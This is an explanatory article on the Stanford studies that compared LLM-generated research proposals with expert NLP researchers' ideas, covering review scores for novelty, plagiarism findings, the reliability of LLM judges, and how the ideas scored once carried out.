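# Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas? The Si, Yang and Hashimoto Study

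## How ideas from experts and from a language model were compared

In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University tested whether a large language model can produce research ideas as good as those of expert researchers. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* reports that expert reviewers gave the model's proposals higher scores for novelty, without knowing which proposals came from the model. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out 43 of the proposals, after which the model's no longer scored higher than the experts'.

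A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to write and reason in words. The ideas in both studies came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM that Anthropic released in June 2024. Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds and studies programs that handle human language. Some recent NLP research concerns prompting, which means getting better results from a finished model by changing its instructions and examples, without retraining it. One published prompting method, Chain-of-Verification, makes a model check its own answers. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York may well list Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago. The method makes the model write a checking question for each name, answer those questions without access to the first list, and then remove the names that don't belong.

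Earlier work could not settle whether LLMs have good research ideas. Several groups had built systems to generate ideas, but they mostly compared these with simpler systems rather than with human experts. Si and colleagues point out that most such evaluations also relied on LLM judges or a small number of human reviewers. Researchers often disagree about untested ideas, so the average of a few opinions depends heavily on who the reviewers are. An LLM judge can score thousands of ideas cheaply, but its scores are useful only if they agree with those of experts, and in the 2024 study they barely did.

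### What counted as a research idea

Each research idea in this study was a written proposal of one to two pages, completed before anyone ran an experiment. The experts and the model filled in the same template. It had sections for the title, the problem statement, the motivation (why existing methods fall short and why the new one should do better), the proposed method, an experiment plan with datasets, models, metrics and sample prompts, test cases, and a fallback plan in case the method did not work. At least two test cases were required, one in which an existing method fails and one in which the new method succeeds. The outputs in these test cases were only what the proposer expected. The experts and the model also received the same sample proposal, a write-up of Chain-of-Verification.

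Every proposal had to fall under one of seven topics, and every topic asked for a new prompting method.

| Topic | What the new prompting method should do | Proposals in each group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factuality | Reduce false statements | 11 |
| Multilingual | Improve work in several languages, or in languages with little data | 10 |
| Coding | Improve the code that models write | 9 |
| Uncertainty | Measure how sure a model is, or make its confidence match its accuracy | 6 |
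| Safety | Resist attacks, or improve security and privacy | 5 |
| Bias | Reduce social biases and stereotypes | 4 |
| Math | Improve mathematical problem solving | 4 |

Si and his co-authors limited the study to prompting because prompting experiments need little computing power and go quickly, so researchers could later carry the ideas out. The review form set similar limits, defining feasibility by what a typical doctoral student in computer science could do in one to two months with plenty of paid access to commercial models but few graphics processors.

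This choice limits how far the results generalize. A prompting method consists largely of text, which is what an LLM produces, so results about such methods may not hold for new ways of training models, let alone for chemistry. Si, Yang and Hashimoto acknowledge that the conclusions could differ in other fields. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, defended the study's method in *Can AIs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, an October 2024 interview with Si, but found the objection about scope more persuasive than the others.

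The abstract of the 2024 preprint of *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* ended with the plan to carry out the ideas. The abstract of the version at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, omits that sentence and calls the study the first "comparison" between experts and an LLM agent, instead of the first "head-to-head comparison". Both abstracts state the main finding in the same words.

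### The three groups

The study had three groups of 49 proposals, each with the topic distribution shown in the table. Human Ideas held one proposal from each of 49 experts. A fiftieth expert's proposal essentially paraphrased an existing paper's abstract, so the authors removed it. The ideas in the other two groups came from an LLM agent, here a program that calls the model many times in a fixed series of steps. The agent generated thousands of ideas and ranked them, and the ones it ranked highest became AI Ideas. For AI Ideas + Human Rerank, Si read the agent's ideas without looking at its ranking and picked the ones he thought best.

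The authors added this last group because they did not trust the agent's ranking and wanted to know how good its best ideas were. Si's choices differed from the agent's, with only 17 of his 49 picks also in AI Ideas according to the paper's text, or 18 according to its table.

Si, the first author, chose the ideas in the reranked group, which raises a concern about bias, especially since the paper discloses that he had expected the AI to win, while Yang and Hashimoto had expected no difference. But his picks cannot explain the main result, since the AI Ideas group, which he did not select, also beat the experts on novelty. Any further advantage of the reranked group does depend on his taste, and nobody made a similar selection of the best human ideas.

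### How the agent produced its ideas

For each topic, the agent first collected up to 120 related papers from the literature. It then wrote seed ideas, or short sketches of a proposal. A model can produce only a limited amount of text in one call, so keeping the sketches short let the agent try more ideas. As Si explained to The Cognitive Revolution, the prompt contained six hand-made examples based on existing papers, and the agent wrote five ideas at a time. The prompt also listed the titles of all earlier ideas, with an instruction not to repeat them. To make the output more varied, in half of the calls the agent added ten papers to the prompt, drawn at random from the twenty most relevant. It continued until it had 4,000 seed ideas on the topic.

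Many of these were near-copies of one another. To find them, the authors used a program that turns each idea into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning, and then computed the cosine similarity of pairs of vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The value is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and gets smaller as they diverge. An idea that scored above 0.8 against any earlier idea on the topic counted as a duplicate. A few of the paper's own examples show that this cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. "Fractal Uncertainty Decomposition" and "Semantic Fractal Decomposition" both break a question into nested parts and estimate the model's confidence in each. They score 0.81, so one was removed. "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting" score 0.77, so they count as two ideas, though many readers would struggle to tell them apart.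 Removing duplicates left about 200 of the 4,000 seed ideas on each topic.

The agent expanded the remaining ideas into full proposals and ran two more checks. The novelty check removed a proposal if the model judged it equivalent to any of the ten most relevant papers. The feasibility check removed proposals that needed too much hardware or manual labour, or contradicted themselves, for instance by assuming no access to a model's weights and then planning an experiment on them. The two checks removed about 1% of proposals.

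The remaining step was to rank the proposals. Si and his co-authors found that the model did poorly when it scored each proposal out of ten, and better when it chose between two. In a test on ICLR submissions, the model was shown one accepted and one rejected paper and picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But those papers described finished work, and the agent had to rank plans. When Si and his co-authors later checked the same method against the reviewers' scores for the study's own ideas, it did barely better than chance.

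To turn pairwise choices into a ranking, the agent ran a five-round Swiss tournament. Each proposal starts with zero points and earns one for each win. In each round, proposals are paired with others that have the same score or the closest available, and none are eliminated. Suppose there are four proposals, A, B, C and D, from best to worst, and the model always chooses correctly. A and B happen to meet in the first round.

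| Proposal | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | beats B | beats C | beats D | 3 |
| B | loses to A | beats D | beats C | 2 |
| C | beats D | loses to A | loses to B | 1 |
| D | loses to C | loses to B | loses to A | 0 |

In a knockout tournament B would have been eliminated after the first round, but here it finishes second. This format also takes only 500 comparisons to run five rounds with 200 proposals, while comparing every possible pair would take 19,900. Each round roughly halves the number of unbeaten proposals, so about six of the 200 end with five wins, which is close to the four to eleven that the study needed on each topic.

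### The experts and their task

The authors recruited 104 people. Of these, 49 wrote ideas and 79 reviewed them, so 24 did both. Most were doctoral students, including 36 of the writers and 63 of the reviewers. The writers averaged 12 published papers and had a median of 125 citations. The reviewers averaged 15 papers and had a median of 327 citations, and 72 of them had reviewed for a major AI conference or journal. The participants therefore did and judged NLP research as part of their ordinary work, though few were senior.

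Each writer chose a topic and had ten days to write a proposal, which took 5.5 hours on average. Writers received $300 each, and the highest-scoring ideas won $1,000 prizes. The reviewers wrote 298 reviews, two to four per idea, and spent about 32 minutes on each. They scored the ideas from 1 to 10 for novelty, feasibility, expected effectiveness, excitement and overall quality, and explained every score in writing. Their comments were about as long as the strengths and weaknesses sections of ordinary ICLR reviews, which suggests that they took the job as seriously as conference reviewers do. Si said in the interview that payments to people totaled about $30,000 and that model fees, including those for early prototypes, came to slightly more.

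Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked the 49 experts where their ideas came from and how good they were. Thirty-seven had thought of their idea on the spot, and the other 12 already had it before the study. On average, the experts ranked their submitted idea in the top 43% of the ideas they had worked on before, which is slightly above the middle. This is not surprising, since they were paid $300 and had ten days, and a researcher with a really promising idea has a good reason to keep it for a paper.

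The agent's proposals went through far more selection than the experts' did. For each topic, the agent generated 4,000 seed ideas, removed duplicates to leave about 200, and sent its top four to eleven to the reviewers. Each expert sent one. The comparison seems fair as a test of what a laboratory would get from each source at roughly similar cost, since a laboratory would use such a system to generate many ideas and then select from them. It is much less informative about whether the model can match researchers at their best, and Si did not claim that it could. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the human ideas represented "average PhD level rather than top PhD level", and that he had wanted from the start to compare the model with an average researcher.

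### Guarding against bias

Si, Yang and Hashimoto let the experts choose their topics first, then took the same number of the agent's proposals on each topic. Otherwise, a difference in scores might have come from the topics, for example if the experts had written mostly about factuality and the agent mostly about mathematics.

Style was a bigger problem. Some experts wrote informally or made grammatical mistakes, so a reviewer could have guessed that a person wrote the proposal and scored it higher or lower for that reason. Si, Yang and Hashimoto therefore had an LLM rewrite all the proposals, including the agent's, in one academic style. The LLM was allowed to change wording and layout but not content, except that it replaced any mention of an older Claude or LLaMA model with the current version, because the older version could also have been a clue. Judges who then tried to tell the experts'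 proposals from the agent's were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

This is good evidence that reviewers could not favour one side on purpose, but the wording may still have influenced them. A phrase such as "quantum superposition" can make a method sound new even to a reviewer who does not suspect that a machine wrote it. Labenz asked Si about this, and Si said the authors had not completely ruled it out and planned to analyse the word choice.

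The rewriting could not even out length either, because the LLM was instructed not to add or remove any detail. The agent's proposals averaged 1,186 words and the experts' 902. It is unclear which side this helped, since a longer proposal may look more thorough but also gives a critical reviewer more to object to. The study's statistical tests account for differences between topics, reviewers and ideas, but not length.

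Reviewers also differ in how generous they are. While the reviews were coming in, Si noticed that some people seemed to dislike prompting research and gave everything low scores. If such a reviewer had seen only the agent's ideas, the score for AI Ideas would have been unfairly lowered. The authors therefore assigned ideas at random within each reviewer's two preferred topics and balanced the groups, so that every reviewer scored at least one human and one AI idea and the authors could compare the scores the same person gave to each kind. No reviewer received ideas from their own institution, which also prevented the 24 people who both wrote and reviewed ideas from scoring their own.

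Writers and reviewers promised not to use AI tools, but Si and his co-authors had no sure way to check. *The Erosion of LLM Signatures* (2025), which tests whether classifiers can still tell human ideas from LLM ones after repeated paraphrasing, avoids this problem by taking its human ideas only from papers published up to 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Si and his co-authors could not do this because they needed new ideas on current topics. If some experts did use AI tools, their ideas would have been more like the model's, and the true gap in novelty scores would probably be larger than the measured one.

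### The planned comparison with published papers

To address the weakness of the expert baseline, the authors set up a second comparison, with papers accepted at EMNLP 2024, a leading NLP conference. In July 2024, they had the agent generate ideas on 23 topics from the conference's call for papers and stored the ideas. The list of accepted papers was due in October, so the agent could not have copied from it. They registered in advance a plan to compare the quality of the agent's ideas with that of the accepted papers and to measure how often the two overlapped.

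As of December 2026, the authors do not appear to have published the results. Their follow-up instead tested the ideas they already had. The objection that the experts were not at their best therefore still applies to the 2024 result.

Other researchers have since used published papers to represent human ideas. *IdeaTaste* (2026) uses a method similar to the overlap check, comparing proposals from LLM agents with papers from 2026 in areas such as code generation and automated research. The proposals matched the papers' problems and motivations many times more often than their approaches and research plans. Some of this gap is expected, since an approach is more specific than a problem, and the human papers also matched one another far more often on problems.

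*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) uses a larger sample, with 11,683 human ideas from papers at three machine learning conferences and in the journal *Nature Communications*. It sorts ideas by the kind of gap they address and how they try to fill it. Published ideas set a much higher standard than ideas a doctoral student writes in an afternoon. But the researchers behind them had already had the chance to run the experiments, drop what failed and change the idea to fit what they found. This is a flaw in the comparison, and the EMNLP comparison would have shared it.

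## Novelty as reviewers judged it and originality against earlier work

Reviewers rated both groups of AI ideas as more novel than the experts' ideas. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* reports the following average novelty scores out of 10.

| Score | Human Ideas | AI Ideas | AI Ideas + Human Rerank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
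| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

On the review form, a 5 for novelty meant that an idea differed from existing ones, but not enough for a new paper, and a 6 meant that the differences were probably enough. The median novelty score was 5 for Human Ideas and 6 for both AI groups, so reviewers typically judged the AI ideas, but not the human ones, to be probably different enough for a new paper. No group's average came close to 8, which meant "clearly novel". For the overall score, a 6 meant marginally good enough for a major AI conference, and all three groups averaged less.

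### Testing the difference

Si, Yang and Hashimoto tested the differences in three ways, because each simple way of counting the data has a weakness. They began by treating every review as a separate data point, with 119 reviews of human ideas and 109 for each AI group. They compared the groups with Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

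Here m is a group's average, s its standard deviation and n its number of reviews. For the novelty of AI Ideas against Human Ideas, t is 0.80 / 0.235, or about 3.4. If the groups did not really differ, a gap this large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. Si, Yang and Hashimoto also applied a Bonferroni correction, which raises each p-value to allow for the number of comparisons, and the corrected p-value was still below 0.01.

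Reviews of the same idea are not independent, so one unusually novel proposal with four high scores could be counted as four pieces of evidence. Si, Yang and Hashimoto therefore averaged the reviews of each idea and ran the test again with 49 data points per group. Both AI groups still scored significantly higher than the human ideas on novelty, with p = 0.03 for AI Ideas and p below 0.01 for the reranked group. When each review counted separately, AI Ideas had also scored significantly higher on excitement, and the reranked group had scored significantly higher overall. Neither difference was significant after averaging (p = 0.08 and p = 0.06, respectively).

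Some reviewers score more strictly than others, and averaging by idea does not correct for this. The last test did, by comparing each reviewer's scores for AI ideas with the same reviewer's scores for human ideas. If a strict reviewer gives a human idea 3 and an AI idea 4, and a generous one gives 7 and 8, both prefer the AI idea by one point. The 70 reviewers who had scored both Human Ideas and AI Ideas rated the AI ideas 0.94 points higher on novelty, on average. For the reranked group, the lead was 0.86 points among 65 reviewers.

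Novelty is the only score on which both AI groups beat the experts in all three tests. The reranked group also beat them on excitement in every test, though Si's taste in reranking may explain part of that lead. The two AI groups share about a third of their ideas, so their results don't independently confirm each other. The reviewers wrote 298 reviews, but the counts for the three groups add up to 337 because 39 reviews of shared ideas are counted in both AI groups.

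In an appendix, Si, Yang and Hashimoto fitted a single statistical model to the review scores, allowing for differences between topics, ideas and reviewers. In this model, the novelty lead of AI Ideas is 0.76 points (p = 0.023), and differences between reviewers account for about twice as much of the variation in novelty scores as differences between individual ideas.

The novelty lead is real but moderate. The paper gives it in points, and its figures are enough to calculate a standardized effect size. The difference of 0.80 points, divided by a standard deviation of about 1.78, is 0.45 standard deviations. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the chance that a random review of an AI idea gives a higher novelty score than a random review of a human idea is

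Φ(0.45 / √2) ≈ 0.62,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With no difference between the groups it would be 0.50. Averaging the reviews of each idea first removes some of the noise, and the same calculation then gives about 0.66. Many human ideas therefore scored higher on novelty than many AI ideas.

### Were the AI ideas less feasible?

The difference in feasibility scores, 6.61 for human ideas and 6.34 for AI ideas, was not statistically significant in any of the three tests or in the combined model. Even so, people often summarize the study by saying that AI ideas were more novel but less feasible. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026), which presents a set of tools for generating research ideas, does so, and the study's own abstract encourages this reading by calling the AI ideas "slightly weaker on feasibility".

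The feasibility scores do not establish whether the AI ideas were less feasible than the experts'. A 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the reviews' standard deviations, runs from about 0.8 points in the experts' favour to 0.2 in the model's, and Si, Yang and Hashimoto wrote that the study was too small to settle the matter. Both groups averaged above 6, the score that the form labelled "feasible". Some written comments make it reasonable to suspect that the AI ideas were less feasible. One reviewer objected that an AI proposal called for fine-tuning BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, although the agent had instructions to keep its ideas feasible. Others found AI proposals too vague to implement.

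### What reviewers rewarded, and how far they agreed

Reviewers apparently did not give ideas lower overall scores for being hard to carry out. The overall score had a correlation of 0.854 with excitement, 0.725 with novelty and 0.642 with expected effectiveness, but only 0.097 with feasibility, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship.

The overall score followed novelty so closely that it is a little surprising the AI ideas did not do better overall. From that correlation alone, we would expect a novelty lead of 0.80 points to produce an overall lead of nearly 0.6. The actual lead of AI Ideas was 0.17, which was not significant. Something else seems to have lowered their scores. It may have been the problems reviewers described in their written comments, which included unsuitable datasets, missing baselines (the existing methods a new one has to beat), unrealistic assumptions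 and weak motivation. Reviewers found the human ideas better grounded in existing research but often incremental. One said a human proposal differed from a known method by only one additional step.

Reviewers also often disagreed about which ideas were good. Si and his co-authors randomly split each idea's reviewers in half, used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarter of ideas, and checked whether the other half sorted those ideas the same way. Over 20 random splits, agreement averaged 56.1%, compared with 50% expected by chance. The same measure gave 66.0% in an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, a machine learning conference, and 71.9% for ICLR 2024 submissions about language models. Conference reviewers see finished papers with results, which probably makes their task easier. Each half in this study also had only one or two reviewers per idea, so some disagreement is unavoidable.

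Individual reviewers' errors tend to cancel out over more than a hundred reviews per group, so low agreement between reviewers does not undermine the novelty result, but it makes any single idea's score a poor guide to its quality.

### Judged novelty and originality

All of these numbers measure how new an idea seemed to a reviewer (judged novelty), not whether it was absent from earlier published work (originality). To connect the two, Si, Yang and Hashimoto used the review form to tell reviewers to count everything that appeared online before July 2024 as existing work and to encourage them to search for it. In 80 of the 298 reviews, reviewers linked to existing papers to explain why a method was not new.

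Still, the reviewers spent about half an hour on each idea and had five scores to justify. If they did not know the earlier paper and a quick search did not find it, an old idea could pass as new. New terminology makes this more likely, because reviewers may not know which older terms to search for.

Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi of the Indian Institute of Science tested originality directly in *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025). They gave 50 AI-generated research documents to 13 experts and asked them to look for similarities with existing work. The experts judged 24% of the documents to be paraphrases of an earlier method or substantially borrowed from earlier work, and the source papers' authors confirmed these cases. The figure was 36% with unconfirmed cases included. In the version published in July 2025, Gupta and Pruthi add that another 32% partly overlapped with earlier work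 and that only a small fraction were completely original.

The documents with copied or heavily borrowed ideas included two of the four AI proposals that Si and colleagues had printed in full as examples. One was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a method for estimating how confident a model should be in an answer. Its source was *Generating with Confidence*, a 2023 paper by Zhen Lin, Shubhendu Trivedi and Jimeng Sun, whose method it matches step by step.

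| Step | "Semantic Resonance" proposal | *Generating with Confidence* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sample | Generate several solutions to one problem | Generate several answers to one question |
| Compare | Have an LLM judge how well each pair of solutions agree | Compute how similar each pair of answers are in meaning |
| Connect | Build a "resonance graph" linking the solutions | Build a graph linking the answers, weighted by similarity |
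| Measure | Derive uncertainty from how connected the graph is | Derive uncertainty from how connected the graph is |

The proposal gives the example of asking a model how far a train travels in 2.5 hours at 60 miles per hour. Three solutions reach 150 miles by different routes. They support one another, so the graph is fully connected and the uncertainty is low. If they had disagreed, the graph would have had weak links and the uncertainty would have been high.

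The proposal's three reviewers in the 2024 study each gave it a 6 for novelty. Two of them pointed out its similarity to self-consistency, an older method that samples several answers and takes the most common one. The third linked to a paper on consistency between a model's layers, but had "not seen the idea of constructing resonance graph" and using its properties to estimate uncertainty. All three missed the closest earlier work, the 2023 paper, which already contained that idea.

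The agent's novelty check also missed it, which is consistent with the agent's checks removing only about 1% of proposals. One reason may be that a search for a phrase like "semantic resonance" can easily miss a paper that uses different words. Even when the search finds the right paper, the LLM has to recognize the same method under another name. A proposal that borrows half its method from one paper and half from another is not equivalent to either, so it passes. Gupta and Pruthi tested automated methods for detecting such copying and found them inadequate as well.

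### How much the plagiarism study shows

The 24% figure is better evidence about originality than the novelty scores are, even if it is somewhat too high. Finding earlier work takes a deliberate search, and a reviewer who is not looking for a source will often miss it, as happened with "Semantic Resonance". The most obvious objection is that the experts had instructions to look for copying, and people tend to find what they are told to look for. Methods in a narrow field resemble one another, and a determined reader can make a loose resemblance look like a match. Confirmation by the source authors helps, though they may be quick to see their own work in someone else's.

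The lack of a human comparison is more serious. Nobody asked the 13 experts to search for the sources of the 49 human proposals, and some of those might also have turned out to be copied. Si and his co-authors had found one paraphrase among them without such a search. A reviewer of Gupta and Pruthi's paper pointed out that a control group was missing. In a message to the conference's chairs, Pruthi and Gupta (2025) replied that they had added an analysis of human-written papers from PeerRead, a public collection of papers and peer reviews. Those papers are not comparable to proposals written in an afternoon, so it remains unknown whether the model copied more than the people who wrote the human proposals.

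Most of the 50 documents were also new. Gupta and Pruthi generated them with a reduced version of the agent, so they may be worse than the proposals the reviewers scored in 2024. This objection seems weaker, because the full agent's filters removed hardly anything and two of the original study's four published examples had the same problem. But four examples are too few to estimate a rate.

As a rough calculation, suppose that 24% of the AI Ideas were copies with average novelty scores, and that reviewers who knew the sources would have given them a 3, the score for ideas with very similar predecessors. The group's average would fall by about 0.63 points, and its lead over the experts would shrink from 0.80 to 0.17. If some human ideas were also copies, the lead would shrink by less. Either way, reviewers still judged the AI ideas more novel, but that may be weak evidence of which group was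 more original.

Si and his co-authors do not appear to have published a reply, though Gupta and Pruthi thank Si for sharing code and answering questions. Researchers also disagree about what to call such cases. Beel (2025), discussing a *Nature* feature on the subject, writes that some researchers fear plagiarism while others see only incremental overlap. The label matters less for judging originality than for assigning blame, because a method that someone has already published is not new, even if nobody meant to copy it.

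### Can language models judge novelty instead?

Expert searches are slow, so many developers of idea-generating systems have an LLM judge novelty. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and other institutions tested how reliable such judges are. They collected 154 ideas from highly rated ICLR 2026 papers whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. They paired each with a less novel idea in the same area. This second idea came either from a poorly rated paper whose originality reviewers had disputed or from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received only the name of the area and had one attempt. They then asked six LLMs to pick the more novel idea in each pair.

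Small changes to the instructions had very large effects. One prompt, adapted from the 2024 study's ranking method, told the judge that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. When the researchers removed the mention of reviewers and asked only which idea was novel, GPT-5.4's accuracy on pairs with a generated idea fell by 52.6 percentage points, to below chance, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. The same edit lowered its accuracy on pairs of human ideas by only about 7 points, so a developer who tested the judge on published papers would have had little warning of the larger drop.

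Giving the judges related papers improved some of them by at most 16 points, but in other cases it made no difference or made them worse. One judge correctly rated a combination of two concepts as novel, then reversed that judgment when given separate papers on each concept. A newer model with unlimited literature search did no better than the best ordinary judge and cost ten times as much. More reasoning did not reliably help either.

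The benchmark has its own weakness, because Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that every generated idea was less novel than the human idea paired with it. As a check, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing the sources, most of which the strongest judge had got wrong, and preferred the human idea every time. This is the opposite of the 2024 result, but these human ideas came from some of the best-reviewed papers at ICLR, while the experts in 2024 had mostly submitted ideas they thought of on the spot. The judges' instability does not depend on the assumption, because a judge that gives opposite answers about the same pair must be wrong at least once.

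Other studies also find that LLM judges and experts disagree. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, found that LLMs give reasons much like those of human experts but often reach different verdicts. In Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria's *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), LLM judges rated model-generated research questions as highly novel, while experts preferred questions based on those asked in real papers.

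A judge that matched human reviewers perfectly could still be wrong about whether an idea is original. The labels in Sternlicht and colleagues' benchmark come from reviewers' comments on each paper, so a judge with a perfect score would reproduce the reviewers' opinions, including their mistakes about earlier work.

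## How well the ideas worked once researchers carried them out

A reviewer who reads only a proposal has to guess whether its method will work. The proposal may depend on an unsuitable dataset or leave out a step that somebody will have to invent. Once a researcher has run the experiments, reviewers can look at the results instead, so the score can change a great deal even if the method stays the same.

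The results of one expert's proposal depended partly on a choice made while carrying it out. The proposal was to make an LLM behave as if it had forgotten dangerous knowledge, without retraining it. One copy of the model would decide whether a question touched on the forbidden topic. Other copies would answer the harmless questions, deflect the rest and check each answer before the user saw it. The researcher assigned to the project tested the system on multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The unmodified model got 49.5% right and the new system 24.6%, about what guessing would give with four options. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 61.3% to 58.4%. But the researcher had used software to refine the prompts, which the proposal mentioned revising only as a fallback. Without that refinement, the system still got 31.7% of the dangerous questions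 right. Reviewers gave the finished project an average overall score of 5.3, a little below the standard of a major AI conference.

### How the execution study worked

Si and colleagues presented the execution study at ICLR 2026. They registered its design and hypotheses in advance and took all the ideas from the 2024 study. They assigned each participant a random idea from that person's preferred topics, without revealing whether a human or an LLM had written it. Participants had three months to write the code, run the experiments and describe the results in a paper of at least four pages.

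Of the 66 people who began, 43 finished, 19 working on human ideas and 24 on AI ideas. They spent an average of about 103 hours each. Si and colleagues paid them $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or roughly $2,700 per project before computing costs, which helps explain why the study is small. Participants could also turn their projects into papers of their own, as several did, which gave them a reason to do the work well.

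Participants could change experimental details, such as the datasets, but not the core method. They had to list every change they wanted to make, and the authors checked the lists. The authors ended and excluded one project because the participant found the idea too vague and had to fill in the method themselves.

Then 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews. Each project received four or five reviews, which took about 53 minutes each on average. Reviewers read the paper and the code and scored the same qualities as in 2024, except that they scored soundness (whether the experiments were technically correct and well designed) instead of feasibility. At the end of the form, they saw an outline of the original idea and scored how faithfully the project followed it. Faithfulness averaged 6.48 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas, and code quality averaged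 3.58 out of 5 for both. So there is no sign that participants carried out one kind of idea more carelessly than the other.

### Scores before and after execution

The ideation-execution gap is an idea's score after execution minus its score before. The table gives the averages, with each idea counted once.

| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Extra fall of AI ideas |
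| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 1.35 |

The AI ideas' average effectiveness score fell by 1.88 points after execution, and the human ideas' average fell by 0.05. Before execution, reviewers expected the typical AI idea to have a decent chance of beating existing methods by moderate margins on a few tests. Afterwards, the AI ideas averaged between 3 (roughly level with existing methods) and 5 (mixed results with small gains). The human ideas averaged close to 5 both before and after.

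The AI ideas fell significantly further than the human ideas on all four scores, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.025 after correction for testing several scores. Comparing the drops is more sensitive than comparing final scores, because it measures each idea against its own initial score.

The human ideas also scored higher on all four measures, but none of the differences is statistically significant when each idea counts once. The lead for effectiveness is 0.66 points, and the reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.7 points in the experts' favour to 0.4 in the model's. Si and colleagues had predicted that the two kinds of idea would differ after execution, but they acknowledge that the study was too small to confirm this. The evidence supports the claim that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that the human ideas were better.

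The results changed when Si and colleagues counted each review as a separate data point. Human ideas then scored significantly higher than AI ideas on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality, though not on novelty. As in the 2024 study, counting reviews separately overstates the evidence, and here all four or five reviewers of a project were also reacting to the same results. The tests were also one-sided, unlike those in the analysis that counted each idea once. One-sided tests here consider only whether the AI ideas scored lower, so they give smaller p-values for a difference in that direction. The analysis that counts each idea once is the better guide to whether one source produces better ideas.

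Neither group did well in absolute terms. An overall score of 4 meant rejection by major AI conferences, and a 3 meant clear rejection. Thane, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argued that matching human ideas of this standard is weak evidence about whether an LLM can innovate. That seems right, although averages don't show how good the best projects were, and those matter most to anyone who can discard the rest. Thane counted three reviews that gave an AI project a 7 overall, enough for acceptance, but a single high score may only mean that one reviewer particularly liked the project.

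### Why the AI ideas fell further

Si and colleagues found that participants made an average of 2.9 changes per human idea and 3.1 per AI idea, all to experimental details. These similar totals give little support to the possible explanation that participants damaged the AI ideas by changing them more. The kinds of change did differ. Participants made 18 changes to datasets and 13 to metrics across the 24 AI ideas, compared with 11 and 5 across the 19 human ideas. The human ideas more often needed someone to write or specify the prompts. One AI proposal called for a set of ethical dilemmas that does not exist, and another called for a comparison with a technique that cannot run on models available only through a company's interface.

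Thane argues that repairs like these may have helped the AI ideas. He adds that the experts would probably have fixed such problems if they had carried out their own ideas, while an LLM probably would not. If so, the AI ideas would have done even worse as written. The forgetting project shows that a detail can matter a great deal, but that was a human idea, and nobody has measured whether the changes helped one group more overall.

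Some changes clearly made a project weaker. The AI idea "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" planned to have native speakers and cultural experts rate the model's outputs. One of the proposal's reviewers thought this analysis "could be a major contribution of this work", and it accounted for part of the proposal's excitement score. The participant who carried out the project replaced the raters with an LLM judge to save time and money. A reviewer of the finished project then complained that, without human ratings, it was hard to tell whether the outputs had become more culturally appropriate.

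Participants replaced human raters in six of the AI ideas and none of the human ideas. When Si and colleagues repeated the analysis without those six, the AI ideas still fell significantly further than the human ideas on every score. The difference for effectiveness was 1.87 points, compared with 1.83 in the full analysis. Replacing human raters therefore explains almost none of the average difference, though it may have affected individual projects.

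Si and colleagues put more weight on what reviewers could see once a project was finished. They sorted the reviewers' comments into ten categories and found that reviews of finished projects covered more of these categories, especially experimental rigour and results. Before execution, reviewers often gave a method the benefit of the doubt. One wrote that an AI proposal on reducing bias would deserve acceptance at any conference if the experiments succeeded, but that it might equally teach nobody anything. After execution, a reviewer could point out that another AI method, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", did not clearly beat a simple prompt asking for empathy. Others noticed weak baselines, unusual metrics or high running costs.

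This explains why scores might fall in general, but not why those of the AI ideas fell further, since reviewers could see the results of the human ideas too. The AI proposals must also have had more weaknesses that were hard to see on paper, or their original scores must have been more inflated. That is plausible for a system that generates thousands of ideas and keeps the ones that look best, because some will look better than they are. Si and colleagues did not test this directly, since they used their count of comments to compare reviews before and after execution, not human ideas with AI ones.

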